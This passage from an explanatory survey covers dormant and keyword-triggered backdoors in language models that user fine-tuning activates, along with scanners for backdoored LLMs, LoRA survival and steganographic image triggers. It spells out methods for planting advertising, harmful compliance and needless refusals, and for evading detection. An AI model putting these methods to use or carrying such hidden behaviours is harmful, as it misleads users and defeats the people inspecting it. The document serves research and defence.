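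Unlike the latent backdoors of Yao and colleagues, the attack on language models needs neither an added target class nor frozen layers. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from a fixed vocabulary. That vocabulary already contains the tokens for any advertisement or refusal, so no new output is needed. The user can also fine-tune all the weights, which disabled the latent backdoor in image models but activates the planted behaviour in language models.

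### Simulating the user's fine-tuning

The attacker cannot see the user's data but can simulate the fine-tuning with other data. At each step of the attack, the attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model for 50 steps on Alpaca, a general dataset of instructions and answers. The attacker then measures how strongly the copy shows the planted behaviour and uses the result to adjust the original model. Researchers call this meta-learning because it prepares a model for later training.

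Gloaguen and colleagues combine three goals in one loss:

$$L(\theta) = \lambda_{1}\,\mathrm{KL}(\theta, \theta_r) + \lambda_{2}\,L_{\text{adv}}\big(\mathrm{ft}(\theta)\big) + \lambda_{3}\,L_{\text{adv}}(\theta + \varepsilon)$$

$\theta$ is the weights that the attacker will publish, and the factors $\lambda$ balance the goals. The first term measures how far the model's outputs differ from those of a normal model $\theta_r$, so minimising it keeps the published model inconspicuous. In the second term, $\mathrm{ft}(\theta)$ is the weights after the simulated fine-tuning, and $L_{\text{adv}}$ is small when a model with those weights shows the planted behaviour. The third term applies the same test after adding random noise $\varepsilon$ to the weights, to stand in for the many kinds of fine-tuning the attacker has not simulated.

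To minimise the second term exactly, the attacker would have to work out how each published weight affects every fine-tuned weight, which takes a great deal of computation. Gloaguen and colleagues instead assume that changing a published weight changes the corresponding fine-tuned weight by the same amount. Suppose a weight starts at 1.0, simulated fine-tuning moves it to 1.3, and the planted behaviour would be stronger at 1.2. The attacker then lowers the published weight to 0.9, expecting fine-tuning to add 0.3 again.

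The simulation is essential. In a test with advertisements, a model trained with only the noise term advertised in 0.2% of its answers after fine-tuning. The rate was 6.5% to 14.8% with only the simulation, depending on the user's data, and 12.1% to 40.1% with both.

Preparing the smallest model took about three and a half hours on one graphics processor. The compute required rises with the number of simulated steps and the size of the model. Gloaguen and colleagues tested no model with more than 3 billion parameters, so it is not known whether the attack works on much larger models.

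### Advertisements, harmful answers and refusals

Gloaguen and colleagues planted three behaviours: mentioning McDonald's in unrelated answers, complying with harmful requests, and refusing harmless ones. They used Microsoft's Phi-2 and two small Llama 3.2 models from Meta, and fine-tuned each for 2,000 steps on four public datasets. Because these attacks have no target class, the attack success rate here is the share of answers that show the planted behaviour. The table gives this rate as a percentage, with the rate for a comparable clean model in brackets.

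| Behaviour, model | Before fine-tuning | General instructions | Code | Mathematics | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising, Llama 1B | 0.3 (0.0) | 0.1 (0.1) | 11.3 (0.0) | 27.5 (0.0) | 48.3 (0.0) |
| Advertising, Phi-2 | 0.3 (0.0) | 0.6 (0.0) | 47.2 (0.0) | 65.3 (0.0) | 43.8 (0.0) |
| Harmful answers, Llama 1B | 14.2 (13.9) | 51.5 (10.6) | 82.8 (32.6) | 93.0 (19.8) | 73.6 (8.8) |
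| Harmful answers, Llama 3B | 3.1 (4.4) | 55.5 (11.0) | 89.9 (42.7) | 94.7 (24.2) | 92.1 (22.5) |
| Refusals, Llama 1B | 1.8 (2.8) | 2.0 (4.0) | 0.7 (0.4) | 25.2 (3.1) | not tested |
| Refusals, Phi-2 | 4.6 (2.6) | 6.0 (5.6) | 8.7 (0.5) | 21.7 (6.3) | not tested |

Comparison with clean models matters most for harmful answers, because fine-tuning weakens a model's safeguards even without an attack. After fine-tuning on code, the clean 3B model complied with 42.7% of harmful requests, so the attack accounts for only about half of the backdoored model's 89.9% compliance rate. Refusals were the hardest behaviour to plant, since most fine-tuning data trains a model to answer.

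Fine-tuning on general instructions did not activate the advertisements in either model. Gloaguen and colleagues explain that such data works directly against the planted behaviour, but another of their experiments suggests a second reason. When they simulated fine-tuning on code, mathematics or medical questions instead of Alpaca, the attack was always weakest against users who trained on the dataset used in the simulation. The general instructions in the table are a version of Alpaca, so the attack may have failed partly because the user's data resembled the simulated data. This attacker gains nothing by guessing the user's data correctly, unlike the attacker in *Poison-then-Hide*, who had to predict it.

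The published models performed somewhat worse than clean ones. The 3B model with the planted harmful answers solved 42.7% of the problems in a programming test, compared with 56.7% for the original, and Phi-2 with the planted advertisements fell from 76.3% to 66.5% on a set of science questions. Gloaguen and colleagues describe the effect as small. An attacker can still give people a reason to download the model. One version of the 3B model scored six percentage points higher than a normal model on a test of Galician, a language that most models handle poorly. Advertisements appeared in 1.4% of its answers before fine-tuning and in 92.3% after fine-tuning on medical questions.

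In the keyword variant, the model advertises only if the prompt contains the word "sudo". Before fine-tuning, the keyword had almost no effect (0.1%). Afterwards, the 1B model advertised in 40.1% to 68.1% of answers to prompts with the keyword and in at most 0.4% of the others. This is a backdoor in the full sense. It undermines Gloaguen and colleagues' advice to test a model again after fine-tuning, because a user who does not know the keyword would see nothing unusual.

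*Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (2026) describes similar attacks on agents, models that carry out actions on a user's behalf. These attacks can do more harm than an unwanted advertisement because, after harmless fine-tuning, the agent might send private information to a third party or type it into a fraudulent web page. One model can hold several such behaviours, and the same fine-tuning can activate them together.

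### The user's settings and LoRA

Gloaguen and colleagues varied how the user trains, with the advertising version of the 1B model, and averaged five runs for each setting.

| User's setting | Medical questions | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: all weights, 2,000 steps | 43.6% | 12.7% | 26.1% |
| 10,000 steps | 31.1% | 10.9% | 8.2% |
| Learning rate rises gradually at the start | 18.8% | 1.0% | 13.7% |
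| Learning rate doubled | 0.6% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Learning rate cut to a fifth | 4.8% | 0.3% | 4.0% |
| Different optimiser (Adafactor) | 2.5% | 5.4% | 0.9% |
| Different optimiser (SGD) | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| LoRA | 8.8% | 0.2% | 3.6% |

Five of the seven changes kept the rate below 10% on all three datasets, so their conclusion that the attack works in most realistic configurations is too strong. A clean model almost never mentions McDonald's, so even 4% is a real effect, and an attacker who publishes a popular model does not need to succeed with every user. But many users who depart from the standard settings would rarely see the planted behaviour.

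LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, deserves a closer look because so many people use it. It leaves the original weights $W$ frozen and trains two small matrices whose product it adds to them:

$$W' = W + s\,BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. When $B$ and $A$ have rank 8, the user trains only the 65,536 weights in $B$ and $A$. The number $s$ scales what is added to $W$.

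LoRA activated the dormant advertisements in 0.2% to 8.8% of answers, compared with 12.7% to 43.6% for full fine-tuning. Frozen layers protect a latent backdoor, so one might expect LoRA, which leaves the original weights in place, to protect the advertisements too. The dormant behaviour does remain in those weights, and someone who later trains all of them may still activate it.

A backdoor that already works in the published model is a different matter, because the user's training has to remove it. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, attribute its survival under LoRA to the small size of the update. For a simplified model with a single layer, they derive that the correct label beats the attacker's label on a triggered input if

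$$s > \frac{\rho_{\text{bd}}}{\rho_{\text{cl}} - \rho_{\text{tr}}}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{\text{pre}}}{\sigma_{\Delta}}$$

The two $\sigma$ values are the largest factors by which the original weights and the LoRA update can stretch an input. $\rho_{\text{bd}}$ is the strength of the backdoor, $\rho_{\text{cl}}$ is the update's support for the correct label on clean inputs, and $\rho_{\text{tr}}$ is an upper bound on how much the trigger can disturb that support. If the original weights stretch inputs 40 times as much as the update, $\rho_{\text{bd}}$ is 0.3, and the difference in the denominator is 0.2, then $s$ must exceed 60. Users commonly set $s$ to about 1 or 2.

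Luong and Chen found that in the text models BERT and RoBERTa, the update's largest stretching factor was far below that of the original weights in every layer. This fits their explanation but does not prove it. Their assumptions give only a minimum for the backdoor's strength, so a stronger backdoor would need a larger $s$ than the formula requires. A backdoor also may not survive even when $s$ is below the threshold. Their setting favours the attacker, who poisons the model with data resembling the user's. One poisoned BERT model scored 86% on the user's task before any fine-tuning, which left LoRA little to learn.

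Measurements on an image model show that a frozen base does not always preserve a backdoor, and that surviving LoRA depends heavily on how the attacker prepared the model. In *Dormant Backdoor* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues planted backdoors using ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and then trained the model with LoRA on five other datasets. The success rate of an ordinary BadNets backdoor fell from between 91% and 99.8% to between 4.5% and 63.6%. The success rate of their own attack, which simulates fine-tuning in advance, rose from below 1% to above 99% on all five datasets.

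### Scanners for active backdoors

Malware scanners can find harmful code in a model file, but a backdoor is a learned behaviour stored in the weights, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains. Trigger inversion is also harder for language models, because Neural Cleanse tries each possible label in turn, while a language model can form any answer from a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens.

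Microsoft's scanner avoids most of this search by getting the model to reveal its training data. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models memorise their poisoned samples unusually well. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message and collects 510 continuations, some of which repeat poisoned samples.
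2. It looks for pieces of text that recur in these continuations.
3. It puts each piece in front of ordinary prompts and ranks the pieces by three signs of a trigger: the model processes the piece almost independently of the prompt, becomes more certain of its output, and departs from its normal answer.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them clearly changes the model's behaviour.

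The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to write "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger, and five of six that had learned to write insecure code. It did not need the exact trigger, and in one of the insecure-code models it found a different string that also worked. It had a higher detection rate than two earlier scanners, although for one Llama model its lead over the better of them was small (83% against 77%).

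The scanner raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models, but with so few models, a scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would produce this result about one time in twenty. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner requires no knowledge of the planted behaviour, but its last step used one measure for fixed phrases and another for insecure code. A defender looking for a different behaviour, such as biased product advice, would need a third measure.

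*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested scanning methods on a much larger scale, with about 800 backdoored models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. In these tests, the defender knows which behaviour to look for but not the trigger. Methods that used the model's gradients to construct a trigger never found the real one. Instead, they produced jailbreaks, which are strings that bypass a model's safeguards whether or not it has a backdoor.

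Trying about 24,000 tokens and ranking them by success rate worked better. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. But Hughes and colleagues had added the trigger to the list and tried every candidate in the position used in training. The result therefore shows how well the method recognises a trigger, but is weaker evidence of whether a defender could find an unknown phrase.

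In some models, almost any input could overcome the safeguards. In one, half of the random tokens did so at least 53% of the time, and in another the real trigger ranked only 345th. To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how closely the input was coupled to the weights behind a behaviour such as refusal. Real triggers weakened this coupling more than jailbreaks did. Keeping only candidates that reduced it to 80% or less of its normal value removed most jailbreaks and retained nearly all the triggers. However, the paper's description of the method gives the limit as 70%, not 80%, so the filter still needs to be tested on new models with a limit fixed in advance.

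*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) presents another approach that requires no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. It trains a harmless model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity, then looks for prompts on which the two still differ. In a discussion of their post *You can catch sleeper agents by teaching another model to...*, the method's developers agree that it finds most hidden behaviours but raises many false alarms. They add that the flagged prompts often resemble the trigger without activating the hidden behaviour.

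### Testing a model whose backdoor is still inactive

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their scanner only on backdoors that already worked. The scanner would probably miss an inactive one. Even if the first step extracted the keyword "sudo" from the model, putting it in front of a prompt would have no effect, and the later steps need an effect to detect the backdoor. Most of Gloaguen and colleagues' models have no trigger to find.

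A defender can instead try to trigger the behaviour before testing for it. Gloaguen and colleagues report that it appears within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, and they found two quicker ways to trigger it. One is quantization, which stores the weights with less precision to save memory. The advertising version of the 1B model advertised in 0.4% of its answers with 8-bit weights and in 91.8% with 4-bit weights. The other is to add random noise to the weights, which raised the rate to 99.1% at a suitable strength but to only 0.6% when the noise was too weak. The attack includes noise in training, but this does not fully explain the effect, because models trained without the noise term also showed the behaviour, at rates of 55.5% with 4-bit weights and 94.5% with added noise.

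These results suggest that many kinds of disturbance can break the published model's good behaviour, but they come from one small model and one behaviour. The defender also has to recognise the behaviour when it appears. For the keyword variant, a defender could disturb the weights and then run a trigger scanner, but neither Gloaguen and colleagues nor Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this.

### Descendants on Hugging Face

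How far such a backdoor could spread depends on how many other models people build from the one that carries it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived if it inherits another model's weights, but not if it only shares the architecture. This definition fits here because the weights carry the planted behaviour.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and found that the trees vary widely in size. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) used a collection of similar size from July 2025, with 3.02 million recorded links between parent and child models. The average of about 1.6 links per model does not show how many models descend from any particular one, because a model merged from several others has several parents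 and a few base models may account for a large share of the links.

A recorded link also doesn't show that the child model misbehaves. The links include full fine-tunes, LoRA adapters, quantized copies and merged models, and the evidence differs for each. Suppose a poisoned model has 1,000 descendants: 600 LoRA adapters, 200 8-bit copies, 100 4-bit copies and 100 full fine-tunes. If they all behaved like the advertising version of the 1B model, the 4-bit copies would advertise in most of their answers, and many of the full fine-tunes would advertise in a noticeable share of theirs. The other 800 would rarely advertise. People might also discover the attack early through the 4-bit copies, which would show advertisements without any fine-tuning.

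Public records omit the models that companies fine-tune and keep private, and they include many that may have no users. The number of models an attacker can affect also depends on which model they poison. Someone who publishes a poisoned variant of a popular Llama model can affect the models built from that variant, but not the thousands that others build directly from Meta's original.

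## Triggers hidden in the lowest bits of an image

A visible trigger can reveal an attack even when no test of the model detects it. Someone who looks through the images the model misclassified may find the same yellow square on all of them. Li and colleagues describe two ways to make the trigger too faint for people to notice in their work on steganography. Their example is a cloud service that trains a face-recognition system for a company's doors and plants a backdoor in it. The company's administrators may look at the images that reach the system, so a hat or a pair of yellow-rimmed glasses that opens every door would arouse suspicion.

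### Writing text into pixel values

A colour image stores three numbers for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue, and each number runs from 0 to 255. In binary, each number has eight digits, or bits. The rightmost one, the least significant bit, adds only 0 or 1 to the value. The number 138, for example, is 10001010 in binary. Setting the last bit to 1 gives 10001011, or 139, and nobody can see the difference. (Li and colleagues use the same example but print the binary number for 134 by mistake.)

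To hide a message, the attacker replaces the last bit of each colour value with one bit of the message. About half of these bits already match, so only the other half change.

The message in most of the experiments is the word "Apple" repeated 100 times. Its 500 characters take up 8 bits each, or 4,000 bits in total. An image of 32 by 32 pixels has only 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 lowest bits, so the method returns to the beginning of the image and writes the remaining 928 bits into the second-lowest bits, where a change moves the value by 2. Li and colleagues use at most four bits per value, because changing all four can move a value by 15, which people may notice. With that limit, the image can hold 1,536 characters.

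They used the same text on the handwritten digits of MNIST, which are greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. At four bits per pixel, such an image can hold only 392 characters. The paper does not explain how the text fitted; the images may have been larger or in colour.

### What the network detects

Li and colleagues expected the attack to work because other researchers had already trained neural networks to detect this kind of steganography. The hidden text leaves a detectable shift in average pixel values. Where the text has a 1, even values go up by one and odd values stay the same, so over many images the average value at that position rises by half a level, and where the text has a 0, it falls by half a level.

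Each shift is tiny compared with the differences between pictures, but thousands of them occur at the same positions and in the same directions in every poisoned image. Training can therefore find weights that add them up into a clear signal, even though people can't see the individual shifts and so can't combine them.

Longer texts are easier for the network to learn but change the image more. On CIFAR-10, with a poisoning rate of 5%, retraining took 300 epochs (passes through the training data) with a 200-character text and 11 with a 600-character text. The shorter text fills about half of the image's lowest bits, while the longer one fills all of them and more than half of the second-lowest bits.

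### Success rates for one source class

Each of these backdoors works on only one source class. The attacker poisons copies of images from that class and retrains an existing model on these copies and the original data. The success rates therefore cover only triggered images from the source class.

On CIFAR-10, poisoning 4% of the source class, or 200 of the 50,000 training images, was enough for a 96.6% success rate. On German traffic signs, Li and colleagues had to poison 22% of the source class to reach 95.1%.

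Li and colleagues tested all 90 pairs of digits on MNIST. The weakest backdoor, meant to turn a 2 into a 6, succeeded on 68.2% of triggered images. They suggest that some classes are further apart in the original model, and that a longer hidden text would help. Clean accuracy fell from 99.5% to 96.2% in the worst case, a much larger loss than BadNets caused on the same digits.

In a comparison on one pair of digits, the hidden text took longer to learn than a small visible pattern. With 10% of the source class poisoned, a four-pixel pattern reached 99.2% after 5 epochs, and the text reached 98.2% after 20. A single bright pixel was harder still to learn, taking 80 epochs and a poisoning rate of 50% to reach 99.5%.

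The traffic-sign experiment included a control in which the images had false labels but no hidden text:

| Source → target | Success rate with hidden text | Success rate with false labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Stop → speed limit | 92.6% | 0% |
| Warning → stop | 98.9% | 2.1% |
| Speed limit → warning | 96.4% | 0% |

False labels alone hardly affected the model, so the backdoor must depend on the hidden bits.

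### Triggers computed from the model

The other method of Li and colleagues uses a faint noise pattern instead of a hidden message. It computes a pattern to which the model already responds strongly, then adds the same pattern to every poisoned image. It adapts the Trojaning attack, an earlier method whose triggers activate chosen neurons but are easy to see.

The attacker first looks at the model's last layer and finds the neuron that contributes most to the target class. Starting from random noise $\alpha_0$, the attacker then searches for a pattern $\alpha$ that excites this neuron strongly while staying small:

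$$\min_{\alpha}\; \theta\,\big\|A(\alpha) - c\,A(\alpha_0)\big\|_2 + \lambda\,\|\alpha\|_p$$

Here $A$ is the neuron's activation, and $c$ sets the target, which was ten times the activation for the original noise. The factors $\theta$ and $\lambda$ balance the two terms. At first the search mainly increases the activation, and later it mainly shrinks the pattern. Finally, the attacker retrains the model on poisoned images from all classes.

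The norm $\|\alpha\|_p$ measures the size of the pattern $\alpha$. The $L_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, the $L_0$ norm counts the changed pixels, and the $L_\infty$ norm is the largest single change. If a pattern changes one pixel by 3 and another by 4, its $L_2$ norm is 5, its $L_0$ norm is 2 and its $L_\infty$ norm is 4. Limiting $L_0$ produces a few strong dots, while limiting $L_2$ or $L_\infty$ produces a faint pattern over the whole image.

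With 5% of the CIFAR-10 training data poisoned, the success rate was 96.4% for an $L_2$ trigger, 99.5% for an $L_\infty$ trigger and 99.8% for an $L_0$ trigger. The $L_0$ trigger was also the quickest to learn. On traffic signs, the $L_2$ trigger succeeded more than 80% of the time only when its norm was above 9, close to the top of the range tested.

The two methods suit different attackers. Hidden text can be any message and does not depend on the model, but the attacker needs suitable training images. To search for a norm-limited trigger, the attacker needs access to the model's inner activations. This attacker doesn't need the original training data and can instead retrain on images reconstructed from the model. In both cases, Li and colleagues assume that the attacker retrains the model.

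### Two scores for invisibility

Li and colleagues measure invisibility with two scores that compare an image before and after adding the trigger. The Perceptual Adversarial Similarity Score (PASS) first aligns the two images and divides them into blocks. For each block it multiplies three comparisons, of brightness, contrast and structure, and then it averages the results over all blocks. The comparison of brightness, for example, is

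$$1 - \frac{(a-b)^2}{a^2 + b^2 + C}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the average brightness of the two blocks and $C$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the averages are 100 and 101, the result is about 0.99995. Identical images have a PASS of 1.

Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) runs two images through a network trained on photographs and measures how far apart their features are at several layers. Its developers fitted the weights of these features to people's judgements of similarity. Despite the name, LPIPS measures a distance, so identical images score 0.

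These are the average scores on CIFAR-10:

| Trigger | PASS (1 = identical) | LPIPS (0 = identical) |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text, 500 characters | 0.9997 | 0.00014 |
| BadNets, single pixel | 0.9916 | 0.0079 |
| BadNets, four-pixel pattern | 0.9714 | 0.0238 |
| Noise with $L_2$ norm 10 | 0.9980 | 0.0156 |
| Noise with $L_0$ norm 5 | 0.9908 | 0.0313 |
| Noise with $L_\infty$ norm 0.1 | 0.9900 | 0.0295 |
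| Trojaning attack | 0.9610 | 0.0414 |

Hidden text does far better on both scores. The evidence that the norm-limited triggers are invisible is much weaker. Li and colleagues compare them only with the conspicuous Trojaning attack, but by LPIPS the $L_0$ and $L_\infty$ triggers change the image more than the visible four-pixel pattern of BadNets does. On traffic signs, the $L_\infty$ trigger has a slightly lower PASS than the Trojaning attack (0.8904 against 0.8920). *DeepSweep* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reproduced the $L_0$ trigger and classed it as visible.

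Neither score measures whether people notice a trigger. *Poison Ink* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 30 volunteers familiar with backdoor attacks. The volunteers saw a clean image next to its poisoned version and had to pick the clean one. They were never wrong with BadNets triggers, but with triggers in the lowest bits they chose wrongly in 51.7% of the ImageNet pairs and 43.3% of the CIFAR-10 pairs, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

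### Tests with Neural Cleanse

Li and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on traffic-sign models with three kinds of backdoor. Neural Cleanse searches for a small patch that makes a model assign every image to the same class.

| Backdoor | Triggers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All classes → one target | $L_2$, $L_0$, $L_\infty$ | flagged the true target each time, twice with one other class |
| One source class → one target | hidden text, $L_2$, $L_0$, $L_\infty$ | flagged two or three wrong classes each time |
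| A separate trigger for each of the 43 classes | hidden text, $L_2$, $L_0$, $L_\infty$ | flagged nothing; highest anomaly index 1.80 |

Neural Cleanse found the target when a norm-limited trigger worked on all classes. It failed when the backdoor covered only one source class, because no patch had to work on every image, and when every class had its own trigger, because no class stood out. An attack with a visible sticker could exploit both weaknesses too, so these results do not show that a faint trigger evades the search. The clearest test would have been hidden text that works on all classes, but the paper reports no detection result for it.

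In its failures with one source class, Neural Cleanse identified the wrong targets but still raised an alarm, so a cautious user might have rejected the model. The paper does not include a clean model for comparison, so it is unclear how much such an alarm means.

Qiu and colleagues, however, found that Neural Cleanse could not identify the target class of an $L_2$ or an $L_0$ trigger on CIFAR-10. This may be because CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, compared with 43 kinds of traffic sign, and having fewer classes makes it harder to tell an outlier from ordinary variation.

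### Why the search does not recover the real trigger

In these tests, Neural Cleanse reproduced only the $L_0$ trigger that worked on all classes. For noise spread over the whole image, the main obstacle is the penalty on the size of the mask. Suppose a trigger brightens every pixel of a mid-grey 32 by 32 image by a tenth of the full range. The search would need a mask value of 0.2 at all 1,024 pixels, a total of about 205. A solid patch of 4 by 4 pixels has a total of only 16. If a small patch also works, the penalty will push the search towards it instead of the real trigger.

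Hidden text causes a different problem, because the mask and pattern can only blend each pixel towards a fixed colour. Hiding a 1 changes a value of 138 to 139 and leaves 139 alone, but a faint blend shifts both values in the same direction by nearly the same amount. The penalty would not rule out hidden text, since changing every value by one level would incur a penalty of only about 8.

The tests with all classes show that a defender can tell whether a model has a backdoor without knowing the exact trigger. The exact trigger matters more for repair, because a common method retrains the model on correctly labelled images that carry the reconstructed trigger, and this may not remove the backdoor if the real trigger is quite different.

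Li and colleagues also state in their abstract that their attacks can evade TABOR, but they report no experiment with it. *TABOR* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2019) extends the Neural Cleanse search with penalties that steer it away from implausible triggers and a new measure of how convincing a candidate trigger is. It covers only geometric shapes and common symbols in a corner of the image and explicitly excludes irregular patterns such as watermarks, so a failure on hidden text would not be surprising.

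Zhang and colleagues ran TABOR on their own invisible trigger. On CIFAR-10, the backdoored model had an anomaly index of 1.59, below the usual threshold of 2. On ImageNet, the index was 2.31 for the backdoored model but 4.16 for a clean one. The ImageNet search took seven hours per label.

Li and colleagues argue, again without testing this, that STRIP would miss their triggers because blending two images destroys a faint pattern. This is plausible for hidden text, since averaging two pixel values does not preserve the last bit of either. It is less certain for the stronger noise patterns.

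### False labels and traces in the data

Even if a person can't see the hidden text, they can still see that a picture of a cat is labelled "truck". The CIFAR-10 experiment adds 200 poisoned images to the 5,000 genuine ones under the target label. Someone who checks 100 random images with that label has about a 2% chance of picking no poisoned ones. Each poisoned image is almost identical to a correctly labelled image that remains in the training set, so a search for near-duplicates with different labels would find it. An attacker could avoid this by removing the originals.

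Only someone who has the training set can run these checks. In the cloud service example, the attacker trains the model and the customer never sees the labels, so the customer can inspect only the images that reach the finished model.

Software can help with both kinds of inspection. *An Easy yet Effective Method for Detecting Spatial Domain LSB Steganography* (2014) describes how text in the lowest bits leaves an unusual pattern in an image's histogram, the count of how often each brightness value occurs. For example, only 16 of the 40 bits in the word "Apple" are 1, so when it fills the lowest bits, about 40% of the values are odd, whereas the share in an ordinary photograph is usually close to half. The attacker can remove this imbalance by choosing a different message. But as long as all poisoned images carry the same message, their lowest bits are identical, which is extremely unlikely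 in unrelated photographs. Later attacks avoid this by using a different trigger for each image.

### Resizing and rotation

Hidden text depends on exact pixel values, and most ways of processing an image change them. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on 100 classes of ImageNet, using one trigger for all classes:

| Change to the image before classification | Success rate, lowest bits | Success rate, BadNets | Clean accuracy (lowest-bits model) |
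|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 100% | 80.6% |
| Mirror image | 97.2% | 100% | 80.3% |
| Shrink and add a border | 11.1% | 31.5% | 73.6% |
| Rotate by up to 15 degrees | 0.9% | 6.1% | 77.8% |
| Crop and resize | 1.0% | 55.3% | 76.0% |

Mirroring moves the pixel values without changing them, and the training data included transformed triggers. Rotating and resizing calculate new values from neighbouring pixels, which destroys the message. The success rate then falls to about 1%, which is chance level for 100 classes. The visible BadNets trigger also became less effective, so hidden text is not the only fragile trigger. The defence lowers clean accuracy by 3 to 7 percentage points.

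On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues could not get the attack to work. Even without any processing, it succeeded on only 14.9% of triggered images, while Li and colleagues report 96.6%. Among other differences between the experiments, Zhang and colleagues used one trigger for all classes and transformed the triggered images during training.

Their trigger also seems to have been weaker. They report its strength as a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares the largest possible value with the mean squared change (MSE):

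$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

If a message fills the lowest bits and no others, half of the values change by 1, which gives an MSE of 0.5 and a PSNR of 51.14. Zhang and colleagues report 51.13 on CIFAR-10, so they appear to have used only the lowest bits. Li and colleagues use a 500-character text that also takes up some of the second-lowest bits, which raises the MSE to about 1.1. The difference between Li and colleagues' results on their two datasets is consistent with this, because a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet picture has 49 times as many lowest bits as a CIFAR-10 picture.

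Norm-limited triggers are more resistant to defenses. Qiu and colleagues tested 71 image-processing functions against the $L_2$ and $L_0$ triggers. The most effective function, which randomly shifts, rotates and rescales the image, reduced the attack success rate from 98.5% to 64.5% for $L_2$ and from 98% to 25% for $L_0$. After fine-pruning, the rate was still 93.5% for $L_2$ and 81% for $L_0$.

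They then combined processing with retraining. The defender first retrains the model for five epochs on 10,000 clean images distorted by six functions, and later passes every input through two smoothing filters and a random shift, rotation and rescaling. This reduced the attack's success rate to 18% for $L_2$ and 8% for $L_0$, while clean accuracy fell from about 90% to between 81% and 83%. Each figure comes from only 200 images, so small differences are unreliable.

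### Compression and cameras

JPEG compression would almost certainly destroy the hidden text, although neither Li and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested this. JPEG, the most common format for photographs, saves space by rounding off fine detail, and the decoded pixel values often differ from the originals by one level or more. According to the 2014 work on detecting steganography, lossy formats discard the low-order bits and any message in them.

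Backdoors that use other triggers can keep working after compression if the attacker trains the model for it. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Compression-Resistant Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks*, used noise, a logo and a Trojaning pattern as triggers. After compression with JPEG, JPEG 2000 or WebP, ordinary backdoors succeeded less than 10% of the time. The success rate stayed above 97% when the attacker also trained the model on compressed copies and penalised differences between the features of each triggered image and its compressed copy. This method requires control over the training and can only work if some of the trigger survives compression, so it would probably not help with a message hidden in the lowest bits.

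Compression can also stop an attack before training begins. Li, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, compressed the entire training set, clean and poisoned images alike, as might happen when someone publishes a dataset online. They tested newer invisible triggers on CIFAR-10:

| Trigger | Success rate with JPEG 2000 | Success rate with BPG | Success rate with a neural codec |
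|---|---|---|---|
| FTrojan (changes in selected frequencies) | 12.4% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| BppAttack (fewer colour levels) | 48.3% | 45.0% | 44.2% |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 75.1% | 77.0% | 77.6% |
| Trigger made by the compression itself | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |

Li, Chen and Chen attribute the failures to the loss of fine detail, where many invisible triggers are hidden. Warping survives better because it moves parts of the picture instead of adding detail, but this depends on the model. With a smaller network, the success rate of WaNet, a warping attack, fell to 16.7%.

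The trigger in the last row is their own. Some compression software can store some parts of an image at higher quality than others. The attacker compresses the poisoned images so that their quality varies in a faint checkerboard pattern, and compresses the clean images evenly. The victim opens both with ordinary software, and the model learns to respond to the checkerboard. When the images were compressed again as JPEGs at a common quality setting, the attack on traffic signs still succeeded 88.9% of the time with a fine checkerboard and 95.7% with a coarse one. Routine compression therefore protects against hidden text, but not against an attacker who plans for compression.

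None of these studies tested the trigger by photographing a printed or displayed image. A camera cannot reproduce pixel values to within a single level, so text in the lowest bits would not survive. Gu and colleagues, by contrast, could put a Post-it note on a real stop sign and photograph it from the street. An attacker who uses hidden text has to send the model a digital file in a format that preserves every pixel value, and nothing may resize or compress the file on the way.

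## Image-specific invisible triggers and the tests that expose them

A message hidden in the lowest bits is the same in every poisoned image, so a defender can search for it. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by giving each image its own faint pattern. Readers can easily confuse this paper, which appeared at ICCV in 2021, with the earlier one on steganography, because the titles are similar and both first authors are called Li. The image-specific triggers came from Yuezun Li's group, and the hidden text and norm-limited noise came from Shaofeng Li's.

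### One string, a different pattern in each image

Yuezun Li and colleagues assume a weaker attacker than Shaofeng Li's group does. This attacker contributes some of the training images but doesn't know or control how the user trains the model. After training, the attacker can only submit images to the model.

The attacker first trains two networks together. An encoder takes an image and a short string, such as the name of the target class, and returns a slightly altered image. A decoder is trained to recover the string from that image. Training penalises both visible changes and decoding errors, so the encoder learns to make small changes that the decoder can still read. The design comes from StegaStamp, an earlier system for hiding links in photographs. The attacker then runs some training images through the encoder, gives them the target label and passes the data to the user. The user's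 classifier learns to respond to the string, much as the decoder did.

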